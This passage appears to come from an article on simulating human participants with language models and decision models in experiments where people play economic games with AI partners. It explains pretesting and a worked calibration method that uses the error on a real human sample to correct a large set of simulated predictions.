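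A newer kind of program, the decision model, may fix the lack of variety. It takes a question with fixed options and returns a probability for each one, without writing text. Saxena and colleagues found that the four best decision models came closer to the spread of human answers than the language models did in 79 of 80 comparisons on the economic games, although they were worse at picking the most common answer. The researchers did not tell the simulated players that their partner was an AI, so we don't know whether decision models would show a penalty of the right size, or any penalty at all.

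In the meantime, simulated subjects are useful for preparing an experiment. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes using them to check whether people from different backgrounds would read a question the same way, before real participants see it. For instance, a designer could look for instructions that leave it unclear who receives the AI's money and rewrite them.

Hullman and colleagues also recommend a way to use simulated answers in the final estimate. The researcher collects answers from a modest number of people, has the model predict the same people's answers, and uses the average error to correct a much larger set of predictions. Suppose the model predicts 60% cooperation with an AI across 10,000 simulated subjects. For 500 real subjects, it predicts 58%, but 45% cooperate. The model is 13 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 47%. This estimate is more precise than one from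 the 500 people alone if the predictions track individual differences well. Otherwise, little is gained.

The correction is valid only for people and partners like those in the human sample. An error of 13 points measured with one AI agent may be 2 points or 30 with its successor. Measuring the new error requires having people play the successor.
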